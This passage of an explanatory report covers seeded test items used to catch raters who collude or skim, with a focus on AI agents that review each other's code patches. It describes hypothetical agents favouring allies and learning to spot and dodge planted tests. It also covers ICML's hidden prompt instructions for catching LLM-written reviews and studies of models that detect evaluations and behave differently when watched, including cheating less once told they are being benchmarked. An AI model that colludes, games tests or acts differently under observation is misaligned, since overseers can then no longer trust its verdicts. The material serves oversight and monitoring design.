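If the company already suspects A, B and C, it can pool their results. Detecting a gap of 20 points takes 62 patches per cell, or about 21 from each of the three raters. However, the result then applies only to the group, since the average would also be 20 if A had a gap of 60 points and the other two had none.

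The company also has to choose the group before looking at the results. Twelve agents can form 220 different trios, and about 11 of these would look suspicious at the 5% level even if nobody colluded. If the company picks the worst-looking trio afterward, it should test that trio again with new items.

*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to test a suspected group without known answers. The test removes the group's reviews and calculates how many of the group's own papers would lose their place at the conference. It then does the same for 200 random groups of equal size. If none of them benefits as much from its own reviews as the suspects do, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/201, or about 0.5%. Two companion tests check whether the group marks down outsiders' papers and whether there is unusual disagreement about the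 group's papers.

In simulations based on a conference with 2,594 submissions, a ring generally had to have about 50 members before a single test was nearly certain to detect it. Combining the three tests lowered this to about 20. The simulated colluders were 2.5 times as likely as chance to review each other. This method could not find a ring of three, but a few planted patches can expose one if the favouritism is strong. The method also needs an honest majority, because a ring that makes up more than half of the reviewers sets the standard for what looks normal.

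### Testing every pair

An operator with no suspects might test every pair of rater and author. Twelve agents make 12 × 11 = 132 pairs, since A's ratings of C and C's ratings of A need separate tests. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about seven innocent pairs would fail.

The strictest common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, 132, which gives 0.038%. Five patches per cell can never meet this standard, because even a perfect split happens by chance 0.4% of the time. The minimum is seven per cell, where a perfect split happens by chance about 0.029% of the time (1 in 3,432).

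The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of accusations that are false, rather than the chance of making any false accusation. The operator sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k/132. A ring of three produces six guilty pairs, and the operator can accuse all six if each has a probability below 0.23%. A perfect split with six patches per cell, at 0.11%, meets that threshold.

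Testing everyone would still require many planted patches, since even three bad ones under each of the other eleven names would add 33 to A's 110 real patches. It is more practical to look for odd patterns in the ordinary verdicts first and plant patches only for the pairs that stand out.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

The company would like to stop planting bad patches once it has an answer. With an ordinary test, looking at the result after every patch raises the chance of a false alarm. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) avoids this problem with a method based on betting. The paper uses the method to monitor whether players in repeated games depart from an expected strategy, but the same idea works for favouritism.

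Suppose A receives bad patches two at a time, one by C and one by H. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake each time that A will favour C:

- If A approves only C's patch, the stake grows by half.
- If A approves only H's patch, the stake shrinks by half.
- If A treats both patches the same way, the stake doesn't change.

If A is impartial, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check after every pair of patches and stop at 20, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. If A always approves C's patch and rejects H's, the stake reaches 20 in eight rounds. If A approves 90% of C's and 10% of H's, it takes about ten rounds on average.

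The operator could bet the whole stake each round and finish in five rounds, but a single result in the other direction would lose all of it. The best bet size depends on the size of the gap, which the operator doesn't know, so Gauthier and colleagues average over many bet sizes. Small gaps still take a long time to detect, because the expected time grows roughly with 1/gap², as it does for a fixed test. To watch all 132 pairs at once, the operator would have to raise the target from 20 to 2,640, which takes 20 favourable rounds instead of eight. Gauthier and colleagues also give a version that limits the share of accusations that are false, and prove that it never raises an alarm later than the strict version.

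*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) gives a general method for turning an ordinary test into a bet. It notes that there may be no best way to bet, because agents may collude in some periods and not in others. If A helps C only before a deadline, A's fair verdicts at other times will weaken the evidence of collusion.

### Dividing a rater's time between seeded and real items

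Every seeded item takes time that the rater could have spent on real work. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for workers who estimate quantities such as prices. In their basic model, each worker's estimates are too high or too low by a constant amount, plus some random error. The operator measures this bias on k seeded items and subtracts it from the worker's other answers. If each worker answers ℓ items in total, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to:

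(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

With more seeded items, the operator can estimate each worker's bias more precisely, but fewer answers are left for the real items. The best number of seeded items is close to the square root of the total number of items each worker answers. For 100 items per worker, the exact optimum is nine, and using only one or as many as 50 would increase the error by about two-thirds. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the optimum rises to about 15.

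The rule fitted data from 386 people who predicted the results of 245 American football games. It recommended too few seeded items for 155 students who guessed the prices of 80 household goods, but this made little difference to accuracy.

An operator can use fewer seeded items by also judging workers on how well they agree about the real ones. If each worker rates 100 items, and there are 10,000 real items and 10,000 workers, in theory only one of the 100 needs to be seeded. But this method works poorly when its assumptions are wrong. In a simulation where the analysis wrongly assumed that workers had no bias, almost half of the items had to be seeded, and the results were still worse than scoring workers on seeded items alone. Colluding workers would break another assumption, that workers make their errors independently. An operator who suspects collusion should therefore score workers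 only on the seeded items.

The square-root rule is designed to correct biased answers, and catching a colluder takes more seeded items than it gives. For a rater with 110 reviews, the rule gives about ten, or two or three for each of the four cells in the two-by-two design. That is too few to detect even a large gap. At 1,000 reviews, it would give about eight per cell. The company should therefore concentrate its planted patches on suspects and give the other agents only a few.

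A colluder can also adapt to the test, like the annotators that Liu, Cai and colleagues modelled. If the colluder approved only every third bad patch by an ally, the company would have to run a much longer test to catch this.

### How much faulty work to seed

Seeded items can also change what raters do, by making it less rewarding to approve work unread. In the peer-verification game, agents learned from accurate feedback to approve work without reading it. *PROVE* explains the incentive in two propositions.

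Suppose a rater knows only that a piece of work is good with probability p. The game awards 10 points per correct verdict, so the rater earns 10p points on average by accepting blindly and 10(1 − p) by rejecting blindly. Blind acceptance therefore earns more whenever p is above one half, which is Proposition 1.

Proposition 2 adds an extra penalty, L, for accepting faulty work:

| | Good work | Faulty work |
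|---|---|---|
| Accept | +1 | −(1 + L) |
| Reject | −1 | +1 |

The expected payoffs without looking at the work are:

- blind acceptance: p − (1 − p)(1 + L)
- blind rejection: −p + (1 − p)

Acceptance pays better when 2p > (1 − p)(2 + L), which is the same as:

p > (2 + L) / (4 + L)

With no penalty, the threshold is again one half. The two strategies are equal when the penalty L is (4p − 2)/(1 − p). In the game, p was 0.87, so the penalty had to exceed about 11.4. The total loss from accepting one faulty piece of work would then have to be more than 12 times the gain from accepting a good one. The break-even penalty rises to 36 if 95% of the work is good and to 196 if 99% is. *PROVE* concludes that penalties are an unreliable fix when training a model, because the right size depends on how good the other agents are and a few rare accidents would dominate the results.

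*PROVE* does not consider seeding, but its formula extends to it easily. If a share s of all items consists of planted faulty work, the share of good work falls from p to p(1 − s). The figures below are this extension, not results from the paper:

| Planted faulty items, as a share of all work | Good work, as a share of all work | Penalty that must be exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 11.4 |
| 10% | 78% | 5.2 |
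| 20% | 70% | 2.6 |
| 30% | 61% | 1.1 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |

For a reviewer with 110 real patches, a 10% share means adding 12 planted ones and a 43% share means adding 83. Few companies would accept adding 83. Making faulty planted patches 10% of the work is still useful, because it keeps the required penalty at or below 16, however good the real work gets.

But a company wants its reviewers to read the patches, not reject them all blindly, and getting them to read takes less seeding. Compared with blind acceptance, a perfect check turns a loss of 1 + L into a gain of 1 on every faulty item and changes nothing on good items. It therefore gains (1 − p)(2 + L) per item on average, and a rater has a reason to check only if this exceeds the cost of checking.

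With p at 0.87 and no penalty, A gains 0.26 by checking. If the effort of checking is equivalent to 0.5, A does better by approving everything unread. If about 14% of the patches were planted faulty ones, the gain would rise to 0.5. With a modest penalty of 1, a little over 4% would be enough. If A catches only four-fifths of the faults, the gain is four-fifths as large, so work that is harder to check needs more seeding or a larger penalty.

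These calculations assume that the company eventually scores every verdict, as happens in the game. Most companies know the truth only about planted items and the few real ones they audit. If the company scores only the planted items, the gain from checking is s(2 + L). With 10% planted and a checking cost of 0.5, the penalty L has to be at least 3. The company would also have to plant and score some good patches, so that raters don't gain by rejecting patches without checking them. None of this works if raters can recognise the planted items.

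### What a failed check leaves open

Even if A has approved enough of C's bad patches, and rejected enough of H's, to rule out luck, A may not be favouring C on purpose. Heiniger and Mercier say it is usually impossible to tell whether a sports judge's bias is intentional. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the text of models from their own family more easily, and that allowing for this reduced the measured favouritism by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the favouritism, but familiarity is a plausible alternative to loyalty. A may find C's code easy to follow and so read it less carefully.

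A's failure is also no evidence that C asked for the favour or would return it. To find out, the company has to test C's verdicts on A's work separately. Identifying the other members of a ring is hard even with a lot of data. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) planted rings of ten reviewers who all asked to review each other's papers. The best detection algorithm identified groups that overlapped with the real ring by only 31% on average (the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either). If the algorithm named ten people, about five would be colluders and five would be innocent.

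Raters may also fail because a seeded item is faulty. Suppose the answer key is wrong for one of the ten items in the original pass-mark test. A rater who is right 90% of the time will usually lose that point, and their chance of failing rises from 1.3% to 4.9%. About 48 of the 980 honest raters would then fail instead of 13, while the number of guessers who fail would stay at 17.

The operator can detect many such errors by checking how the other reviewers did on the same item. If nine independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, the chance that five or more of them get a sound item wrong is less than one in a thousand. *SemStyle* revised or removed a few gold questions that workers consistently missed. However, reviewers that run on the same model could all miss a real fault, so an engineer should look at the item before the company discards it.

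## What happened when human raters were checked this way

A pollution regulator, a question-and-answer website, a university course and a scientific conference have each checked human ratings against an outside answer. The regulator's raters were in the position most like A's, because the people they rated also paid them.

### Pollution auditors who worked for the polluter

From 1996, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor then reported to the state's pollution control board, which could disqualify auditors for false reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that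 the board, the auditors and the plants all considered the system unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The researchers worked with the board to test a new system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

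- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

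Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect them. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants' readings for smoke and dust particles were above the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors had put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. A reading just under the limit spares the plant a penalty and presumably attracts less attention than a very low one.

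The pattern was similar across all eight pollutants. These approximate figures follow from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. These figures are averages, and a single mismatch proves little, because a plant's emissions can change in ten days.

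Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm's reports on plants that had hired it with its reports on plants it had been assigned. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at an assigned plant. This is a favouritism gap in which the allies are paying clients. It is unlikely to have arisen because the clients were cleaner, since plants were placed under the two systems at random. A stricter comparison, which also subtracted the back-check readings, found a gap in the same direction but had too little data to rule out chance.

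Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. They had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

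Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because an honest report put only them at serious risk of the board's penalties. The board issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, compared with over 70% where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

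### Why the effect of back-checks alone is unknown

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, and 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The parts also depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work, even with some risk of a back-check. If auditors were assigned but nobody checked them, a plant could secretly pay its auditor for a good report. Higher fees without checks would mostly give auditors more money.

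Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, when failing a back-check carried no stated penalty. They may have expected the board to drop inaccurate auditors, or they may have reported more because they had no client to please. When accuracy began to affect pay, the pollution they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trend. This suggests the bonus had a separate effect, although the researchers did not randomise when it started.

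The most direct evidence on back-checks comes from the final season, when the colleges began to visit plants under the old system. Auditors who had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at those plants. Duflo and colleagues think these auditors had realised that those plants could now be checked too, but call the evidence tentative. The theory of random audits would also predict this result.

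The company with twelve AI agents already assigns reviewers at random and pays them itself. These were two of Gujarat's changes, and A, B and C still trade favours. The company can't learn from the trial how much it would gain by adding only the back-checks.

The trial also lasted just two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit report in each year, but the main findings on false reports held up when the researchers adjusted for this. They estimated the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and, much less confidently, the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

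### Planted posts on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and volunteers review new posts and edits. Some reviewers used to approve everything, partly to earn the badges the site awards for reviewing. Its parent network, Stack Exchange, responded by mixing seeded items, called review audits, in with the real ones. Stack Exchange's explanation of the system lists nine sites that use these audits.

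The network's software chooses or creates the audits automatically:

| Reviewer's usual task | What the audit contains | Source of the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge new or low-quality posts | An old post | Users flagged it and it was later deleted, or it has many upvotes and no downvotes |
| Decide whether to close or reopen a question | An old question | It was closed quickly with no answers, or it has a high score and no votes to close |
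| Approve or reject an edit | An edit with random words inserted | A program wrote the edit, so it is bad by design |

An old post with 50 upvotes would be easy to recognise as an audit, so the software resets the displayed score to zero. It also hides the author or shows a new user instead. This makes the audits useless against a ring, because a reviewer who approves everything a friend posts won't see the friend's name on an audit.

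Reviewers who pass get a thank-you message, while those who fail see a message that begins "STOP! Look and Listen", as Stack Exchange quotes it, and an explanation of what was wrong with the post. A single failure has no other consequence. Repeated failures, especially within a short time, can lead to a review suspension of a few days or longer. Only moderators and staff can see a reviewer's full record.

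Many complaints concern audits whose answer key is wrong. For old posts, the key comes from what other users did, and they make mistakes. Visitors sometimes upvote a question that breaks the site's rules, and a careful reviewer who votes to close it fails the audit. A reviewer may also think a question copies an older, popular one when it is that same question with its score hidden. The randomly generated edits don't have these problems.

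Chris S, a moderator on the sister site Server Fault, wrote while the network was still adjusting the system that reviewers failed over half of the audits in some areas. Many of those posts had no clear right answer, and in several queues the expected answer was whatever a moderator had done. If careful reviewers also failed half of such audits, a quarter of those reviewers would fail two in a row. Most other audits had high pass rates.

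Reviewers can dispute an audit on the site's discussion pages, and other users can then vote on the post so that the software stops misusing it in audits. Moderators can shorten or lift a suspension caused by bad audits. In 2018 the network also tightened the rules for choosing spam examples in two of the queues. Those examples now come only from posts that the software deleted after enough users, or one moderator, flagged them.

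Other users complain that audits are too easy to spot. Some could identify the planted edits by their nonsensical titles and slow loading. This doesn't worry Stack Exchange much, because most ways of recognising an audit require the reviewer to open the post and look into it, which is what audits are meant to encourage. That reasoning works for reviewers who click "approve" without looking, but not for dishonest reviewers who are willing to look. Stack Exchange asks users to report anyone who reviews badly but passes every audit.

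Long-standing users have credited the audits with making most habitual approvers stop or improve. This is plausible, since a suspended reviewer can't approve anything and an immediate explanation could teach a beginner something. But this is their impression from watching the queues, and there was no comparison group like the one in Gujarat.

### Students who grade each other's essays

Wright and Leyton-Brown, who helped work out the minimum audit rate for peer grading, also used spot checks in a real course. In *Mechanical TA*, Wright and Thornton describe the software they built with Leyton-Brown for a course on computers and society at the University of British Columbia. About 70 students each wrote a roughly 300-word essay every week, which was more than the teaching assistants could grade. Each student therefore graded three classmates' essays, and graders and writers didn't know each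 other's identities.

The software divided students into supervised and independent reviewers. Everyone began as supervised. A teaching assistant also graded every essay these students reviewed, and the assistant's grade counted instead of theirs. The assistant marked the quality of their reviews too. Students whose reviews were good enough became independent, and their grades then counted.

Supervised students reviewed only each other's essays, which saved the teaching assistants a lot of work. If a third of the class is supervised and reviewers are assigned at random, about 70% of essays will have at least one supervised reviewer and need a teaching assistant's attention. With separate groups, only a third will.

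Independent reviewers got full marks for each review unless someone checked it. The software selected some essays for spot checks at random and added every essay graded above a set threshold (80% in 2013). This stopped students from avoiding work by giving everyone a high grade. A teaching assistant who found a poor review could also mark that reviewer's earlier reviews. Students could appeal against a grade, but had to explain why in at least 100 words.

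In the third year, 2013, the course added calibration essays. These came from earlier classes, and four teaching assistants had agreed on the correct grades. A student could ask for one at any time, grade it, and immediately see how their grade differed from the official one. A student with enough good results became independent. Calibration essays were seeded items that students knew about, so they could show whether a student was able to grade well, but not whether the student did so when unaware of being checked. Wright and Thornton planned to hide some among the real essays later.

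The results differed a good deal between the three years. In 2011 the standard for independence was low, and spot checks and appeals sent many students back to supervision. In 2013 nearly a third of the class became independent after one assignment and everyone did by the end, with only one student sent back. No student became independent before the first assignment, however, so the teaching assistants still had to grade all the essays for that assignment. The teaching assistants also marked reviews that year, and those by independent students were clearly better than those by supervised students.

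How much students learned from the calibration essays is less clear. Exam grades were higher in 2013 than in the two earlier years, but the course had also introduced a more detailed grading guide. With each calibration essay, the grades students gave came about 0.085 points closer to the official grade on a 20-point scale, or about one point closer after twelve essays. Part of this improvement may be an artefact, because the analysis lined up each student's attempts by the date of promotion, and students who earned promotion through calibration had to do well just before it.

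Dawson (2015) found that students considered calibration helpful for learning to review, but many still doubted their classmates' ability, even though the staff were satisfied with it.

Wright and Thornton don't report any test for favouritism, but the design made favouritism difficult. If the software handed out essays at random among 70 students, each had about a 4% chance of receiving a particular friend's essay in a given week. They would also need to recognise the essay without a name on it. From 2012, the final grade was the median of three reviews. If two classmates give an essay 12 and 13 out of 20 and a friend gives it 20, the average is 15, but the median is 13.

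### Estimating effort from the grades

Spot checks continued to take up much of the teaching assistants' time, so the group looked for a way to learn more from the grades themselves. Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference*, assume that students make an effort on some essays and not on others. With effort, the grade is:

reported grade = true quality + the student's bias + random error

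A student who makes no effort usually picks a grade near the class average, which is the safest guess for someone who hasn't read the essay. The program starts with rough assumptions about every student and essay, and adjusts them together until they fit the reported grades. It treats the teaching assistants as always making an effort. It also treats calibration essays, on which the whole staff had agreed, as especially reliable evidence.

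The researchers tested this on four classes of about 120 students. Each class produced between 6,088 and 7,068 peer grades. Teaching assistants spot-checked between 474 and 644 of the roughly 1,320 essays in each class, or a third to a half, which is a much higher rate than Gujarat's 20%.

The researchers tested the model by hiding some of the grades and having it predict them. Allowing for lazy grading clearly improved the predictions in the first two classes but not in the other two. The later classes had done more to discourage lazy grading, so there was probably less of it. The researchers could not compare the model's grades with the truth, because most spot checks had targeted essays with suspicious grades or graders with poor records, which helps to find problems but can't show how accurate an ordinary grade is.

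In simulated classes, the program's ranking of students by reliability had a correlation of 0.6 with the true ranking after one week and 0.9 after eight weeks. Effort was harder to estimate, with a correlation of 0.3 after one week and about 0.7 later, because a lazy student who gives the class average looks much like a careful one who happens to receive average essays.

A colluder would be harder still to detect, because the model gives each student a single bias that applies to everybody's work. Suppose a student grades 40 essays, adds two points each to two essays by a friend, and grades the rest fairly. The student's average bias over all 40 is only 0.1 points on a five-point scale. To catch this, the model would need a separate bias for each pair of students, and most pairs would have only one or two grades to estimate it from.

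*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes a rebuilt version of the software, used in classes of 118 to 194 students. The new version can mix calibration essays in with real ones, and it uses the estimates to decide whom to supervise. When the course introduced the estimates, students' average rating of how fair their grades were rose from 2.7 to 3.25 out of 5. Appeals fell from about one per student to 0.57, which the instructors attribute mostly to a new button for reporting bad reviews.

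The program's estimates of students' grading ability rose by up to 36% during a term. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown regard this as strong evidence that students learned to grade. But the program initially rates every student as a poor grader and updates that rating as evidence comes in, so some of the rise could occur even if nobody improved.

### Hidden instructions in conference papers

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) planted something in every paper it sent out for review. It allowed one group of reviewers to use large language models to understand papers and polish the wording of reviews, and banned another group from using them at all. It applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either rule was fine.

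*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers drew up a list of 170,000 phrases and randomly picked two for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, hidden from people but readable by a language model, to include both phrases in the review. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

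There are over 14 billion possible pairs of phrases, so an honest reviewer is extremely unlikely to use the right pair by accident. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 0.0001. A person also checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it. Ordinary software for detecting AI text could not have matched this accuracy, because the conference received roughly 80,000 reviews and wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones could have produced hundreds of false accusations.

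The method identified 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers deleted those reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged, and deleted everything these people had written.

Most of the 506 were also authors. Each paper submitted to ICML had to name a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other papers in return. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the 398 reciprocal reviewers named on them had broken the rule. ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all of their papers rejected. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers also collect the names of people who violate its ethics standards and may give those names to other conferences or journals on request.

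One objection to the penalty is that it also punishes co-authors, who may have known nothing about the review. The threat gives them a reason to choose a trustworthy reviewer, but they can't supervise that reviewer. The rejections also disrupted the conference. Some rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, other papers lost reviews and needed new reviewers, and the organisers expected some punished reviewers to stop responding.

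The method also misses many cases. The hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could remove them or rewrite the model's text. Agarwal and colleagues say they may have caught only the most careless cases, in which someone gave a model the PDF and pasted in its answer. If models followed the hidden instructions 80% of the time, about 200 more of these careless reviews would have gone undetected.

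Unlike a seeded item, which checks whether a verdict is right, the hidden instruction checks only how the reviewer worked. A flagged review could still be a good one, and the organisers say they are not judging its quality or the reviewer's intentions. The check would miss a reviewer who reads every paper and deliberately marks down a rival, but it would flag one who asks a model for a fair assessment and copies it.

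### Favouritism, inattention and changed behaviour

| | Favouritism | Inattention | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Detected, towards paying clients | Probably detected, as skipped measurements | Yes, among auditors and the worst polluters |
| Stack Overflow | Not tested, because audits hide the author | Detected | Likely, but only from users' impressions |
| Mechanical TA | Not tested | Detected, along with poor grading | Likely, but the course changed in other ways too |
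| ICML | Not tested | Detected only when reviewers copied from a model | Not measured |

Only the Gujarat case provides good evidence of favouritism, because only it compared the same raters' verdicts on people they had a reason to please with their verdicts on people they did not. The colleges' readings showed that the reports were false, but a lazy auditor who copied last year's figures would also file false reports. The comparison between clients and assigned plants points to the payment as the cause.

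The other three could have looked for favouritism with information they already had or could easily collect. Stack Overflow could have left the real author's name on some old posts and checked whether certain reviewers approved bad posts by particular people. The teaching assistants could have compared a student's grading errors on friends' essays with those on everyone else's, if they knew who the friends were. ICML could have made the same comparison for co-authors and rivals, although it would have needed trusted evaluators to re-rate the papers.

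Only the Gujarat experiment assigned the checks at random, so it has the strongest evidence that behaviour changed. Its auditors knew the back-check rate in advance and eventually lost money for inaccurate readings. Stack Overflow's reviewers and the Canadian students also got feedback while they could still use it. ICML's reviewers learned of their failures after submitting their reviews, so any effect on their conduct would have to appear at a later conference.

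## Whether raters can learn to recognise seeded items

A rater who can spot planted patches could escape detection, much as ICML's reviewers could by removing the hidden instructions. A could judge the planted patches honestly, keep a clean record, and go on approving everything else that B and C write.

For this to work, A has to suspect that some patches are tests, tell those patches from real ones, and give different verdicts on the two. A rater may have one of these abilities without the others.

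### What gives a planted item away

The simplest clue that an item is seeded is that it has appeared before. Suppose the company has 50 planted patches and gives each reviewer ten of them, chosen at random, every month. Working alone, A will on average have already seen 20% of the planted patches it receives in the second month and 49% of those in the fourth. If A, B and C share what they have seen, those figures rise to 49% and 87%. When the paid workers studied by Checco and colleagues pooled information to identify a small gold set, they spent more time on the suspected gold questions without neglecting the others. But those workers had no allies to favour, and a ring has more to gain from treating the two kinds of item differently.

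A can sometimes recognise a planted patch by its fault. C may never have made that kind of mistake before, or an otherwise polished patch may contain one glaring error. Even a convincing fault is a clue if planted patches contain faults more often than real ones. Suppose planted patches make up 10% of what A sees, and 20% of real patches are bad. If every planted patch is bad, 36% of the bad patches A finds are planted. If half of them are bad, the figure is 22%. If 20% are bad, it is 10%, the same as the planted share of all patches, so finding a fault doesn't help A judge whether a patch is planted.

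A planted patch may also lack a history. A real patch usually follows a request, a few failed drafts and some discussion, and other code later comes to depend on it. The operator can invent the request and the drafts, but has to keep the faulty patch out of the product. If A approves C's discount patch and the shop's code is unchanged a week later, A has some evidence that the patch was planted.

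Feedback can also reveal a test, because a message explaining what A missed confirms that the patch was a check. After a few such messages, A can work out what the checks have in common. Stack Overflow's reviewers get messages like this, and some complain that the audits are easy to spot. An AI agent that keeps no memory between reviews can't learn from reuse or feedback unless someone trains it on the results.

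### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories have tried for years to hide tests from experts. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) reports that accredited laboratories must test their examiners regularly, but most use only tests that the examiners know about. Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind* argues that such tests can't give reliable accuracy rates for ordinary casework, because people behave differently when they know that someone is watching.

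The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas began planting mock cases among its real ones in 2015. The programme depends on case managers, who handle contact between the people who request tests and the analysts who run them. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls this arrangement necessary for blind testing. An analyst who never deals with the requester has little chance to notice that no real investigator sent the evidence. Mock cases also go through packaging, storage and reporting, so they test the whole laboratory as well as the analyst.

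The mock cases vary as real ones do. The centre submitted 317 blind blood samples for alcohol analysis between September 2015 and July 2018, of which 89 contained no alcohol and 228 contained one of five concentrations. In the fingerprint unit, the centre's quality staff planted 376 prints in 144 cases over two years. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) used software to measure the quality of those prints and checked whether quality was related to the examiners' conclusions. The company could similarly compare the length and complexity of its planted patches with those of real ones.

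Houston's analysts identified only 51 (about 5%) of the 973 blind samples that the centre submitted across its sections between 2015 and 2018 as tests. The true recognition rate may be higher, because an analyst can recognise a test and not mention it. The analysts also had much less reason to look for tests than a ring of raters would, because they had no collusion to hide.

The programme did not need a large budget increase, although *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* warns that smaller laboratories without a quality division would find it hard to copy. The most useful part for the company to copy is the case manager. If all patches reach A through a central queue, and A sends its questions to the queue instead of the author, planted patches and real ones arrive with the same amount of history. This works only if A has no other way to contact C.

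### How often AI models suspect a test

AI models suspect tests much more often than Houston's analysts reported suspecting them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

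That figure measures how often the model suspected a test, which doesn't by itself show that it can tell tests from real work. If a model also suspected a test in 96% of its real jobs, its suspicions wouldn't help it distinguish the two. If it behaved well whenever it was suspicious, it would also behave well in almost all of its real work, which is what the operator wants.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of how often AI models suspect they are being tested. The study compared six models' behaviour in a safety test, which checks whether a model respects warnings, with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

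These models can tell tests from real work to some extent, but they also raise many false alarms. If a tenth of a rater's items are planted, and the rater suspects 80% of those and 15% of the real ones, only 37% of the items it suspects are planted. The matching between tests and real cases was approximate, and the written reasoning may leave out some of the model's suspicions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that Anthropic's models are aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

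According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), newer models more easily detect signs that a test is artificial, such as synthetic data or inconsistent responses from the tools they use. A new generation of models can therefore recognise tests that the previous one mistook for real work.

### Whether suspicion changes the verdict

Models may differ greatly in how much they change their behaviour when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's, Fable 5.1's, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single task and a line chosen because it seemed the most telling, and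 peralice calls the results very tentative.

Anthropic has looked for such changes inside its models. A judge scored transcripts of automated tests, using readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

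Hsu and Arnesen found that all six of their models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. How often a model did so seemed to depend heavily on what it thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of attempts where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Similarly, if reviewer A thinks a planted patch is meant to test whether it cooperates with colleagues, it may approve a patch that it would otherwise have rejected.

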